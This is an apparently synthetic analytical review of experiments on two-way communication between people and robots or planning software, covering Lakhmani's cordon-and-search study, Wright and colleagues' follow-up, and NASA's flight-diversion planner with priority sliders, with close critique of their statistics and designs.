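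Lakhmani concludes that asking people about their priorities doesn't make them pay more attention to whatever should determine those priorities. That may be right, but this test was unlikely to show otherwise. The ten awareness questions also included "What is your current priority?", with the same two answers to choose from. Every participant seems to have answered it five times in each scenario, whether or not the robot also asked it. If the question did make people pay more attention, it would have done so in all four conditions.

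The second set of icons may have helped slightly. Participants scored about 77 per cent on comprehension with it and 72 without it (p = .07, omega squared .05), and Lakhmani thinks this justifies more work on such displays. The dissertation gives the same statistics for projection, but the projection averages differ by less than half a percentage point, so the statistics reported for projection are probably a copying error.

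Even the comprehension result could overstate how well participants understood the situation. The extra icons displayed the participant's current priority, which was the answer to one of the three comprehension questions, so someone who had glanced at them just before the screens went blank could have answered that question from memory.

### Workload and trust

Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which scores things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration from 0 to 100. Neither the question nor the second set of icons changed the average significantly. It was 44.9 with the question and 43.9 without it (p = .32, omega squared .00), and 45.8 with the second set of icons and 43.0 without it (p = .08, omega squared .03).

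Participants therefore did slightly worse when the robot asked them something but didn't report having to work harder. Lakhmani suggests that the effect was too weak for them to notice, or that it disappeared when they rated the whole task. Designers can't rely only on asking operators whether a robot's questions bother them, because operators may honestly say no while missing more of what happens in the street.

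Trust did not change significantly with the question (p = .27, omega squared .00) or with the type of display (p = .10, omega squared .02). The printed trust averages are all between 61 and 62, apparently out of 84, but several appear under more than one condition, so they can't all be right.

The wording of the questionnaire is a more serious problem. In the version printed in the dissertation, people rate statements such as "I am wary of automation" and "Automated systems are dependable". These concern automation in general, so a participant could find one robot much more trustworthy than another and still give the same answers both times. Lakhmani also measured participants' unconscious attitudes to automation beforehand, by testing how quickly they associated machines with good and bad words. Those scores were almost unrelated to trust afterwards.

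Lakhmani chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so the lack of significant differences in trust, situation awareness and workload doesn't rule out small effects.

### A more likeable robot

Participants formed a better opinion of the robot when it asked them something. They rated it from 1 to 5 on the Godspeed scales, a set of questionnaires widely used in robot research. The robot that asked scored 2.87 for animacy, or how alive it seemed, against 2.67 for the one that didn't (p = .02, omega squared .07). The likeability scores were 3.33 and 3.14 (p = .05, omega squared .06), and the perceived intelligence scores were 3.91 and 3.67 (p = .02, omega squared .08).

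The question had no detectable effect on how human the robot seemed or how safe people felt with it. The second set of icons did not significantly change any of the five ratings, though likeability came close (p = .08). Displaying the robot's understanding of its teammate improved its ratings less than having it ask a simple question.

Lakhmani tested the effect of the question on fifteen outcomes, and five were significant, with p-values between about .02 and .05. Chance alone would produce about one such result in fifteen, so it's unlikely that all five are flukes. But they call for some caution because they aren't independent. A missed event is also one fewer correct identification, and people who like a robot may well rate it as more intelligent too.

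Lakhmani mentions an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had people teach concepts to a robot. The teachers found the robot more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach when it asked questions. That robot had a use for the answers, because it was supposed to be learning from them. Lakhmani's robot was equally competent in all four conditions, so its higher rating for intelligence reflected only how it communicated.

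Lakhmani regards the better ratings as useful. People who like a robot may be more willing to answer its questions, and people who consider it intelligent tend to go along with what it does. But that tendency could be dangerous if asking questions makes a robot seem more intelligent without making it better at its job, because people may then go along with more of its mistakes.

### Where the answers went

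The answers did not change what the robot did. Lakhmani describes the exercise as a "canned" simulation, meaning that its course was fixed in advance, so clicking on "robot safety" or "information flow" did not affect how careful the robot was or how often it reported. The dissertation contains no analysis of the answers, such as how often participants chose each priority.

It is less clear how the answers affected the robot's display. One of Lakhmani's aims was to compare a display based on what the robot inferred from watching the participant with one that it updated by asking. But Lakhmani also designed the robot so that it never misjudged what the participant's decision process should be. Its icons were already right before it asked, so the answers had no errors to correct. When the robot asked a question but showed only its own icons, participants had no display showing whether their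 answer had registered.

Another limitation, suggested by the phrase "should be", is that the participant's priority was not really a preference. When "What is your current priority?" came up during a freeze, Lakhmani marked the answer right or wrong, which makes sense only if the situation determined the priority. If, for example, the training had taught participants to put robot safety first when a dangerous vehicle was in the street, someone who clicked on "robot safety" would be remembering a rule. A robot that had the same rule and could see the vehicle wouldn't need to ask. The supply robot, by contrast, needed someone to tell it that the troops could wait.

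The only message from the participant that a real robot could have used was the warning that someone was approaching the building. Participants were supposed to send it in all four conditions, including the two that Lakhmani calls unidirectional, so the labels describe only whether the robot asked about priorities. Even the warning couldn't improve the outcome of the shared task, because Lakhmani notes that the scripted simulation gave participants no way to use the robot's model of them to keep intruders out.

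The experiment included two-way communication but did not meet the requirements for two-way transparency. The robot showed what it believed about the participant in two of the conditions, and the participant could answer a question in two. The answers never improved the robot's understanding or changed its plan. Barnes and colleagues expect the agent to understand the mission's objectives and each partner's role as the situation changes, but this robot followed a script and didn't need that understanding.

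Lakhmani and three colleagues seem to have later taken a similar view. Wright and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Lakhmani and others as an example of research on unidirectional communication, in which the agent informs the human but receives no input in return. They add that the effects of letting a human change an agent's goals have "yet to be explored".

### Being asked and being understood

A teammate's question can improve a person's opinion of that teammate in two ways. The person may like being asked, whether or not the teammate understands the answer, because it suggests interest and gives them a part in the conversation. Or they may like that the teammate understands the answer and acts more sensibly as a result.

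Lakhmani's results are evidence for the first. The ratings improved even though the answers didn't affect what the robot did. They also improved at least as much when the screen showed only the robot's own icons, so that participants couldn't see whether the robot had registered their answer. In that condition, the question raised perceived intelligence from 3.57 to 3.88 and animacy from 2.59 to 2.87. With both sets of icons, the ratings rose from 3.76 to 3.93 and from 2.74 to 2.86. The differences between these rises are not significant, but there's no sign that people needed to see the robot's understanding before they rated it more highly for asking.

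Participants may still have believed that their answers mattered. Nobody asked them whether they did, and six minutes with a robot that never got their priority wrong probably gave them little reason to doubt it. In a longer exercise they might have noticed that "robot safety" and "information flow" led to the same behaviour, and a question that had seemed intelligent at first could have become a nuisance. The ratings show how people respond to a robot that asks questions when they have had little time to find out whether their answers affect its behaviour.

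The second set of icons had a similar weakness as a test of being understood, because the robot never misread the participants and the icons only showed them what they already knew about themselves. Lakhmani supposes that participants looked at the icons now and then, or learned during training what the robot would believe and rarely checked. This is a guess based on the scores, since the experiment didn't record where people looked. It is plausible because a display of the robot's beliefs is most useful when one of them is wrong and the person can do something about it.

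To separate the two effects, researchers would need two robots that ask the same question at the same moments, one that acts on the answer and one that carries on as before. A third robot could get the same information without asking the participant, perhaps from the experimenter, and act on it. The participant's priorities would also have to be ones that the robots couldn't work out from the situation. If people rated the first robot no higher than the second, being understood would have had no effect on their ratings beyond that of being asked.

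Performance needs the same comparison, because Lakhmani's design could show how answering the robot hurt performance but not how it might help. The main performance measure was how well participants identified events in the street, and telling the robot their priorities could not make that easier. The experiment also didn't score how well the robot searched the building. If the robot had used the answers, it might have searched in a better order or sent fewer messages while the street was busy, and that could have justified missing an extra event every three scenarios.

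## Who has the last word: the second cordon-and-search experiment

The robot in Lakhmani's experiment already had the right answer to the question it asked. Wright and colleagues, a team that included Lakhmani and Chen, ran a second cordon-and-search experiment with a robot that could be wrong. It assessed each person who entered the area and asked its human teammate to check the assessment. The researchers had the robot tell some participants whether it agreed with their answer and give the others no reply.

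### Checking the robot's view of a stranger

As before, the participant watched a simulated street while the robot searched a building. When a pedestrian appeared, the robot judged whether the person was dangerous and whether they were passing through or trying to get inside. It then asked the participant whether its understanding was accurate. A participant who thought it was wrong picked a description from a list of three, one of which was always correct.

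This suits the study of two-way communication better than a question about a priority that the situation already settles. The participant can see what the robot believes, and some of those beliefs need correcting. But those beliefs are about a stranger in the street, so the exchange reveals little about how a supervisor might convey what she wants.

Wright and colleagues call the version that ended with the participant's answer "directive" and the version with a reply "nondirective". They took the terms from Norton (1978), who described directive communicators as dominant, precise and often contentious, and nondirective ones as friendly, tactful and encouraging. They had some reason to expect style to matter, because Rau and colleagues (2009) had found that Chinese participants were more likely to accept a robot's suggestions when it made them implicitly, while German participants were less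 likely to.

The labels fit this experiment badly, though. The "directive" robot accepts correction without a word, which is hardly domineering, and the other robot judges its teammate's answer, which isn't obviously tactful. The labels make more sense as descriptions of the human, who states the facts in one condition and submits them for review in the other. But Wright and colleagues also predicted that people would like the "directive" robot less, so they treated the style as the robot's.

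Each participant worked with one version of the robot through two scenarios. In light traffic, a new person or vehicle appeared about every ten seconds, and in heavy traffic about every five. Wright and colleagues recruited 45 people but excluded 13, eight because of equipment failures, four because of their colour vision test results and one because of a mistake in the order of conditions. That left 32 people aged 18 to 26, 15 in the directive group and 17 in the nondirective group. The researchers expected the robot's reply to draw attention away from the street, so they predicted that the nondirective group would do worse.

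### Slower to spot a threat

The reply had no detectable effect on how accurately people answered the robot. They got 64 to 69 per cent of their answers right in all four combinations of style and traffic. In heavy traffic, the nondirective group took slightly longer to answer (4.0 seconds against 3.6), even though the reply came after the answer. Perhaps people took more care when they expected a verdict, or were still reading the last one when the next question arrived.

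The larger differences were in how well they watched the street. In the table, d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread.

| Measure | Traffic | Directive | Nondirective | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons correctly identified | Light | 75.0% | 67.9% | 0.31 |
| | Heavy | 77.3% | 60.0% | 0.63 |
| Dangerous persons correctly identified | Light | 92.8% | 88.2% | 0.30 |
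| | Heavy | 86.1% | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| Time to identify a person | Light | 3.5 s | 4.3 s | 0.64 |
| | Heavy | 3.9 s | 4.9 s | 0.54 |
| Time to identify a dangerous person | Light | 4.2 s | 4.0 s | 0.08 |
| | Heavy | 4.0 s | 6.0 s | 0.85 |

Wright and colleagues report that, over both scenarios, the directive group correctly identified 73.0 per cent of people and the nondirective group 58.8 per cent (d = 0.58, p = .122). The groups differed most in how quickly they identified dangerous (armed) people in heavy traffic, where the nondirective group took two seconds longer (p = .022). People crossed the area in about ten seconds, so this delay was a fifth of the time available to identify them.

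The groups did not differ in how often they correctly identified stopped vehicles or the large trucks that counted as suspicious. Wright and colleagues attribute this to the vehicles being easier to identify than the pedestrians. Participants could recognise a suspicious truck at a glance, because only one type and colour qualified, but had to look at a pedestrian several times to see whether the person was armed or heading for the building. They suggest that the robot's reply used up attention that only the harder task required.

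That would make sense if the trucks had been easy, but the false alarms suggest they weren't. The report puts false positives for suspicious vehicles at between 59 and 67 per cent in every condition, far higher than for any other category. Participants found most of the suspicious trucks, but they seem to have reported many innocent ones too.

### How much the numbers can support

Few of these differences are statistically significant. Wright and colleagues noticed that the observed power of their identification tests (the probability of detecting a real difference) was below 0.3, but the effect sizes were often medium or large. They concluded that the groups most likely differed and that the sample was too small to show it. They therefore ignored the p-values and interpreted the effect sizes, counting any d above 0.5 as a reportable difference.

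This reasoning doesn't work. Observed power is calculated from the same difference and sample size as the p-value, so a test that misses significance always has low observed power, whether or not a real difference exists. Effect sizes from small samples are also unreliable. If the robot's reply had no effect, groups of 15 and 17 people would still differ by an effect size of more than 0.5 in about one comparison in six.

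Wright and colleagues don't always keep to their own threshold either. For dangerous persons, the directive group scored 89.5 per cent overall and the nondirective group 82.4 (d = 0.43, p = .229). They correctly say that this is not a reportable difference, but their summary says that the results supported the hypothesis. They also say in their discussion that the nondirective group gave more false reports of stopped vehicles, although they reported no difference in their results section.

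The report also gives two figures for the share of people the nondirective group identified in heavy traffic, 49.4 and 60.0 per cent, in different comparisons. The figures are consistent if three of the 17 participants identified nobody correctly and only the lower figure includes their zeros. Wright and colleagues describe the lower figure as "no better than chance", but chance on this task wasn't 50 per cent, because a participant had to notice the person and press the right one of several buttons, and anyone who did nothing would have scored zero.

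The missing zeros affect the main comparison too. For the overall difference in persons identified, the text gives p = .122 and the appendix gives p = .345. Both are right if one member of the directive group identified nobody in either scenario and the calculation in the text left that person out. Including that person lowers the directive group's average from 73 per cent to about 68 and the effect size from 0.58 to 0.34. The same correction reduces the effect size from 0.63 to 0.49 in heavy traffic and from 0.31 to 0.08 in light traffic, which leaves all three below the threshold of 0.5.

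The overall comparison seems to include the nondirective group's zeros but exclude the directive participant's. Excluding someone who identifies nobody may be reasonable, since that person may have misunderstood the task, but a fair comparison would apply the same rule to both groups.

The remaining result is the two-second delay in identifying dangerous people in heavy traffic. It is the only one of the appendix's 36 comparisons between the styles with a p-value below .05 (the appendix misprints it as .220), and chance alone would produce about two such results. Two things support it: the researchers had predicted that the nondirective group would be slower, and that group was also slower to identify persons in general. The effect is plausible but needs to be replicated. Wright and colleagues set out to learn how communication style interacts with task load, but they report no test of that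 interaction, so it is unclear whether the delay grew with the traffic.

The researchers also looked for links between performance and personal traits. The appendix holds 234 such correlations, and they drew attention to those with p-values up to about .08. Chance would produce around 19 that low, and they found 13. One of these was in the directive group, where people with a stronger unconscious preference for automation gave fewer correct answers to the robot (r = −.48, p = .067). Such people might be more likely to accept the robot's mistakes, but the correlation could also be due to chance.

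### A robot that disagrees

The robot's disagreement had no detectable effect on people's trust in it, although Wright and colleagues had expected serious damage. On a seven-point scale, average trust was between 5.3 and 5.6 in every condition. Their questionnaire was better than Lakhmani's because participants rated the system they had just used, with separate ratings for how it gathered information, analysed it, made decisions and acted. With so few participants, however, the experiment can't rule out a difference of about half a point in either direction.

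Situation awareness did not differ between the groups, though the data need checking. The table lists 34 people, but the experiment had 32. Its rows for perception and comprehension are also identical, so at least one is probably a copying error.

The reply didn't change people's opinion of the robot's character either. Both groups found it less lively and less likeable in heavy traffic, when they had less time for it. Both versions of the robot asked questions, so the experiment couldn't test Lakhmani's finding that people prefer a robot that asks.

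Wright and colleagues don't report how often the robot disagreed with participants or what made it disagree, so it is hard to judge how much it provoked them. If it disagreed only when participants were wrong, they may have had no reason to resent it, but then the robot must have had the right answer all along and had no need to ask. If it sometimes disagreed with a correct answer, the unchanged level of trust would be more surprising, and perhaps worrying.

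### Two measures of workload

The eye-tracking and questionnaire measures of workload differed. On the NASA Task Load Index, the nondirective group averaged 51.6 overall and the directive group 53.0 (p = .711). The directive group reported more physical demand, 19.0 against 8.8, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .057), and both groups were sitting at a desk and clicking a mouse.

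The eye-tracking data seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In heavy traffic, blinks lasted an average of 0.47 seconds in the nondirective group and 0.27 in the directive group, and the gap was almost as large in light traffic. Wright and colleagues take longer blinks as a sign of greater mental workload. In heavy traffic, the nondirective group also fixed their eyes on more points, about 866 against 821, but the difference was not significant (p = .163).

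The researchers attribute the mismatch to feedback. Participants in the nondirective group learned after each answer whether the robot agreed. Earlier research had found that positive feedback makes people feel more competent and motivated, and that a mixture of praise and criticism can have the same benefit if given informally. So these participants may have worked harder without feeling it. The directive group received no such feedback and couldn't judge how well they were doing, which may have made the task feel like more of an effort.

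This could be true, but nobody measured how competent the participants felt. The closest measure was the questionnaire's rating of their own performance, which did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .269). Their ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration were also similar. The explanation would apply most naturally to those ratings, but it is less clear why a lack of feedback should make a task feel physically demanding.

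A simpler possibility is that the questionnaire was not sensitive enough. Doubling the rate at which people and vehicles appeared ought to have increased workload, but it hardly affected the overall scores. The nondirective group averaged 52.9 in light traffic and 51.6 in heavy traffic, and the directive group averaged 53.2 and 52.8. If the questionnaire couldn't detect that change, it could easily have missed the effect of a short reply from the robot.

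Blink length doesn't seem to have tracked workload either, since blinks lasted about as long in heavy traffic as in light traffic in both groups. The groups were made up of different people, and the report gives no measurements from before the task, so they may have blinked differently to begin with. In heavy traffic, individual averages also varied almost four times as much in the nondirective group as in the other group, so a few people with very long blinks may account for much of the difference between the groups. Pupil size did respond to traffic in the nondirective group, where pupils were slightly wider in the heavy scenario (3.55 millimetres against 3.47), but it did not differ significantly between the groups.

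### Communication style and feedback

Wright, Lakhmani and Chen also published the experiment in a journal in 2022, without Schwartz, the report's third author. They changed "The Effect of Communication Style" in the report's title to "The Effects of Communication Style and Feedback". The new abstract gives more space to the disagreement between the eye tracker and the questionnaire, and suggests that feedback may explain the results. It also corrects the report's abstract, which reversed the design by saying that each participant experienced both styles and that different groups had different levels of traffic. The main conclusion in both versions is that task load affected performance more than style did.

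The new title names two effects, but the experiment didn't test them separately, because everyone who got the nondirective style also got feedback and nobody in the directive group did. The reply also gave the robot the last word and added a message to read. Any of these differences might have slowed people down. They may have been reading the message, brooding over a disagreement, or checking the next pedestrian more carefully because they expected the robot to judge their answer.

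Testing a few more versions of the robot would help to separate them. One could reply "message received", which takes a moment to read but gives no verdict. Another could save its verdicts until the end of the scenario, so that participants got feedback without interruptions. If the first version slowed people as much as the original reply did, the extra message would probably be the cause.

Wright and colleagues conclude that style mattered less than having more to do in a fixed time, which seems the most sensible reading of uncertain results. Their advice to designers is harder to accept. They write that designers can let an agent have the "final say" "with little concern" if it needs to, although they also say that the extra exchange suits tasks in which timing is not crucial. Timing is crucial when guarding a street against armed people, and their clearest result is a delay in noticing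 those people.

### Answers that changed nothing

Both groups answered the robot's questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking them was worthwhile. Wright and colleagues promise a comparison with one-way communication in their introduction, but the design has no one-way condition. In their conclusion, they write that earlier work had already shown the benefits of two-way communication. They cite the paper that proposed the Dynamic SAT model, which did not test those benefits, and Lakhmani's paper on performance, in which participants did slightly worse when the robot asked them something.

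*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, an online experiment with 72 participants, included a baseline of this kind. It compared a silent robot with several that communicated during simulated search and rescue, and participants generally trusted the silent robot less. In the cordon-and-search task, a similar baseline would be a robot that displays its view of each pedestrian but cannot receive corrections.

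Even with that baseline, the best result any form of two-way communication could achieve in this experiment was to do no harm. Wright and colleagues state that the participants' answers did not affect the outcome of the simulation or their own task. If the robot mistook an armed man for a harmless passer-by and the participant corrected it, a real robot might then have guarded the door or moved away from the window. The simulated robot carried on with its script, so the participant had looked away from the street for several seconds without any benefit to the team.

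The robot might not have benefited from listening, either. Participants answered correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so if the robot had adopted every answer, it would have been right about that often on the pedestrians they discussed. That would be an improvement if it was right half the time on its own, but a decline if it was right 80 per cent of the time. Wright and colleagues don't report how accurate the robot was before it asked. Participants might also have answered more carefully if something had depended on their answers.

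This means that who has the last word matters in practice, which it did not in the experiment. A robot that can reject an answer may avoid acting on its teammate's mistake, but it may also ignore a correction it needs. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to let the robot act on what it believes after the exchange and count how many armed people get into the building.

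## Changing the priorities a flight planner uses

In both cordon-and-search experiments, the simulated robot followed its script regardless of what its teammate told it. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center built a planning tool that responds to its operator. When an airliner can't continue to its destination, the tool ranks alternative airports. An operator on the ground can change the weight given to fuel, time or medical care, and the tool then ranks the airports again.

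The researchers took their idea of two-way communication from the cockpit. After a series of accidents in which the crew was at fault, airlines adopted teamwork training called Crew Resource Management, which teaches captains to listen to junior crew members and junior crew members to speak up. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, applies this to automation. In a medical emergency, for example, the pilot may have information about the hospitals near an airport that the automation lacks, and needs a way to enter it. The automation should offer alternatives and show its confidence in them.

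Battiste, Lachter and colleagues add in *Human-Automation Teaming* that the person and the software should discuss goals explicitly, rather than leave the software to infer what the person intends. The sliders on NASA's planner are a simple way to do that.

### A planner with sliders

The project began with the question of whether airliners could fly with one pilot in the cockpit instead of two. Someone on the ground would take over part of the second pilot's work. The job would resemble that of today's dispatchers, who plan and follow an airline's flights and share responsibility for their safety with the captain. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (2017), Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested a version in which the ground operator followed up to 30 simulated aircraft.

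When one of the aircraft has to divert, the operator picks a play for the type of event, such as a medical emergency, much as an IMPACT operator picks one for a type of mission. Each of the 13 plays starts the planner with its own preset weights. The planner rates nearby airports on each factor, combines the ratings into an overall score and recommends the best few.

The weights appear as sliders above the recommendations. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, shows six sliders, for risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care. Weather has no slider, so presumably it counts towards risk. Under the sliders, a table gives the figures behind each recommendation in units the operator can use, such as nautical miles instead of a score. A window on the map adds the airport's recorded weather broadcast, runway details and short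 statements of the planner's reasons.

In one of Brandt and colleagues' examples, the operator calls the medical play, which gives extra weight to arrival time and medical facilities. The planner recommends Cheyenne, where a trauma centre lies three nautical miles from the airport. The table shows the operator that Denver is closer to the aircraft but its trauma centre is further from the runway. An operator who thinks the passenger needs to be on the ground sooner can raise the weight on arrival time and run the query again.

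Sliders are of limited use to someone who can't tell what the planner is doing with the current settings. Ten dispatchers and pilots had tried an earlier version that already let them adjust the weights. One of them complained, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing", and relied more on personal judgment as a result. Battiste and colleagues report this as one of the problems that led them to work on transparency.

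### What a weight tells the planner

An invented example shows how the weights work. Suppose that only medical care and time matter, and that the planner scores each from 0 to 1. Airport A scores 0.9 on medical care and 0.5 on time. Airport B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the weight on medical care is *w*, the weight on time is 1 − *w*, and the totals are:

A: 0.9*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

B: 0.4*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.5*w*

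| Weight on medical care | Airport A | Airport B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.80 | B |
| 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | A |

The totals are equal when 0.9*w* = 0.4, which makes *w* about 0.44. Below that the planner recommends B, and above it A.

Now suppose that the planner recommends B and the operator answers "choose A". The aircraft goes to the right place, but the planner can conclude at most that her weight on medical care is somewhere between 0.44 and 1. The next choice might be between airport C, with 0.8 on medical care and 0.3 on time, and airport D, with 0.4 and 0.9. C scores higher only if her weight on medical care is above 0.6, so her earlier choice doesn't settle which she would prefer. If she had set the weight to 0.7, the planner could work out that she would prefer C, which would score 0.65 to D's 0.55.

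Even the conclusion that her weight is above 0.44 follows only if she chose A for its medical care. She may have picked it because a colleague had just told her that B's runway lights were out. A planner that inferred her weights from her choices, as some robots do, would then get them wrong. Stating the weight avoids this error because it shows directly which factor she is changing.

The advantage depends on the planner using the weight again. In NASA's tool, each new play has its own preset weights, and Brandt and colleagues don't describe any way for an operator's adjustment to carry over to the next emergency. That may be sensible, because someone who favours medical care for a heart attack doesn't necessarily want it for a broken weather radar. But it means a slider saves the operator less effort than it would on the supply run, where one change of priority could apply at every later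 fork. If she already knows which airport she wants, selecting it directly is quicker than using the slider.

### Six operators and two ground stations

Brandt and colleagues recruited four dispatchers, with a median of 11 years' experience, and two airline pilots who had each flown more than 10,000 hours. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the teaming features on and one with them off. The order varied between participants. Each scenario called for about six diversions, for reasons such as bad weather, a lavatory fire or a critically ill passenger.

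The plainer station also had plays and ranked recommendations, but it had no sliders or table of factors, and its checklists were on paper instead of on screen. The two accounts differ on whether it showed the planner's reasons. Brandt and colleagues say the window with those reasons appeared in both conditions, while Strybel and colleagues say the plainer station showed only the weather broadcast. Either way, the stations differed in several features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sliders. It also lacks a condition in which the planner gets no information about the operator's intent, because choosing a play specifies the kind of emergency to plan for.

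The participants all preferred the station with the teaming features. On a scale from 1 (the plain station) to 9 (the full one), their ratings averaged 8.50 for which automation they preferred to interact with and 8.33 for which reduced workload. They also liked the weights, rating them 8.33 out of 9, and agreed that the weights helped the automation handle unusual situations (7.83).

Their opinion of the planner itself improved less clearly. Their average confidence that its recommendations were appropriate was 6.67 with the features and 5.33 without, not a significant difference among six people (p = .17). Their confidence in the diversions they chose themselves was significantly higher with the features, at 7.83 against 6.33 (p = .01). One participant said the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

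Strybel and colleagues measured what the same six people did.

| Average per change of flight plan | With teaming features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 101.2 s | 63.7 s | .026 |
| Time looking at the planner | 53.6 s | 27.5 s | .009 |
| Time looking at the map | 38.0 s | 20.7 s | .10 |
| Time looking at other displays | 9.6 s | 15.5 s | .06 |

Operators took over half a minute longer to send a new flight plan when they had the teaming features. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers nearly five nautical miles in that time. The delay hardly matters if the problem is fog at the destination an hour from now, but it could matter with a fire on board. Moving the sliders accounts for only part of the delay. When participants didn't move them, they still looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, compared with 27.5 at the plain station (p = .08), so they probably spent time on the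 table as well.

The extra time might have been worthwhile if it led to better diversions, but whether it did is unknown. Strybel and colleagues raise the question but report no measure of how good the chosen airports were. Neither account gives the number of times a new weight put a different airport at the top, or how often the operator then accepted that airport.

Workload may have fallen with the teaming features. Participants rated it from 1 to 5 at regular intervals, and Strybel and colleagues report lower ratings with the features, but they give the averages only in a graph and report no significance test. Battiste and colleagues cite the eye-gaze data as further evidence of lower workload. This is hard to accept because the gaze times in the table add up exactly to the time taken, so they show only how operators divided their gaze during a longer task. Operators did look less at other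 displays, and perhaps they found it easier to have the information in one place.

In a follow-up, Battiste and colleagues put the tools on a tablet in a simulated cockpit, where twelve airline pilots each flew three short scenarios with them and three without. The pilots significantly preferred having the tools, but their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ between the conditions. The paper's abstract is more favourable. According to the abstract, pilots reported less workload, and the features increase trust when it is appropriate and reduce it when it isn't.

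### Can operators set the weights they mean?

A slider helps only if the operator can put it where her own judgment would put it. Strybel and colleagues recorded which weights the participants moved:

| Event | Participants who moved a slider (of 6) | Weights they moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in the lavatory | 5 | Distance |
| Bad weather at the destination | 2 | Distance, arrival time |
| Fire in the wheel well | 1 | Arrival time |
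| Medical emergency | 1 | Distance, arrival time |

They list no adjustments for the other four kinds of event, which included an open cargo door and an overheated windshield. Nobody changed the weights for risk, fuel, services or medical care. So these experienced operators could tell which factor to change, at least in an obvious case such as a fire. The record doesn't show whether they moved the slider by the right amount.

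The right amount is hard to judge because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. Suppose the time scores in the airport example fall steadily from 1 for an airport right below the aircraft to 0 for one 100 minutes away. B is then 10 minutes away and A is 50. If a programmer stretches the scale to 200 minutes, B's score rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and A's from 0.5 to 0.75. The planner now switches from B to A at a medical weight of about 0.29 instead of 0.44. An operator who sets the weight to 0.35 therefore gets B on the first scale and A on the second, even though her priorities are the same.

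NASA's sliders run from "min" to "max", and the pilots in the follow-up asked for better labels on the anchor points, which is reasonable if they couldn't tell what a given position meant. A label could give the tradeoff at each setting, for example that ten extra minutes in the air count as much as twenty extra miles to a hospital, so that the operator could decide whether she agrees with it.

Distance and arrival time overlap, because a nearby airport is usually also quick to reach. Operators who raise both weights may count nearness twice and lower the priority of medical care more than they meant to.

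The operator does not have to get the number right the first time, since she can move a slider, look at the new ranking and move it again. This could help her discover what she wants. It could also let her decide on Denver first and then adjust the weights until the planner recommends it. The recommendation would then look like independent support for Denver when it only reflected her own choice. People could become more confident in their choices this way without choosing any better, though nobody reports that the participants did this.

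A better test would have operators set their weights and then choose between pairs of airports with the rankings hidden. If an operator's weights favour one airport but she keeps choosing the other, either the weights don't match her judgment or the tool has left out something she cares about.

### What the sliders leave out

The second possibility is real, because a weighted total lets every factor make up for any other, and some factors in aviation shouldn't be traded off that way. In the invented example, if medical care has a weight of 0.2, an airport with no medical care but a perfect score on time would total 0.80, which equals B's total and is well above A's. If the passenger will die without a surgeon, no saving in time should make up for the missing hospital. The operator can raise the medical weight until that airport drops down the list, but this also changes the order of all the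 others. To consider only airports with a trauma centre, she needs a filter. A planner may apply limits of its own, such as a minimum runway length, but the operator can't add one with any of the six sliders.

The operator can't use sliders to correct a fact either. If she hears that the trauma centre at Cheyenne is full tonight, lowering the medical weight would be wrong, because medical care matters as much as before and only Cheyenne's score has changed. Shively, Lachter and colleagues give a similar example of what a pilot might know, the quality of the local hospitals. They suggest a "scratch pad" where the operator could enter a course of action and the automation would predict its risk, fuel use and arrival time. That would help her compare Denver with Cheyenne, but she would still need a way to tell the planner that the hospital is full.

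Sometimes the planner has the relevant facts but combines them in a way that doesn't match the operator's goal. If a passenger is sick, the operator wants to minimize the time it takes to reach a doctor, which is the flight time plus the ambulance ride. The planner's table lists arrival time and distance to the trauma centre separately, and the operator has to balance them with two sliders. She could express her intent better with a single figure for time to treatment than with any setting of the sliders.

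Weights also don't convey the operator's reasons. If she raises the weight on arrival time because of a fire, that reason expires when the crew puts the fire out, but the slider stays where she left it. The name of a play, such as "Medical emergency", conveys more of this information because it identifies what has gone wrong. A designer could in principle attach a filter for trauma centres to it, or a reminder to reconsider the weights if the patient recovers. Choosing a play from a menu may therefore convey more intent than setting six sliders, provided that someone has foreseen the emergency.

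### Agreeing beforehand who does what

Plays also divide the work between the operator and the automation. When an operator calls a play on the full station, a checklist appears with her tasks in white and the automation's in blue. Participants rated the checklist 8.67 out of 9, although one preferred to keep the paper version too.

The checklist is a basic form of what Shively, Lachter and colleagues call a working agreement, a package of goals, procedures and responsibilities that a team can prepare in advance and call up quickly. An agreement can make authority conditional. For instance, the automation might follow a route on its own unless it detects a hazard, when it must ask the operator before continuing.

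Working agreements can also set when the automation should propose a new route. To stop it from doing so every time the wind shifts slightly, an agreement might allow a proposal only when the difference in risk or cost passes a threshold, or let the automation make small changes without asking. The Dynamic SAT model doesn't specify how large a mismatch should trigger a new plan, but a team can record that in a working agreement. Shively, Lachter and colleagues don't say how to choose the threshold.

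The lavatory fire shows the risk of fixing priorities in advance. If five out of six operators move the same slider, the preset probably doesn't suit the emergency. The obvious remedy is to change the play so that operators don't have to correct it during the emergency. Designers could use a record of such adjustments to improve the presets between flights, while keeping the sliders for cases the presets don't fit.

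Shively, Lachter and colleagues also want agreements that shift tasks to the automation when the operator is overloaded. The automation would have to detect the overload and announce the change without distracting the operator. As an alternative, they suggest a button or dial that would let the operator decide when to shift tasks. The checklists that Brandt and colleagues tested were simple lists without such conditions. The researchers were still working on versions with branch points and different levels of automation.

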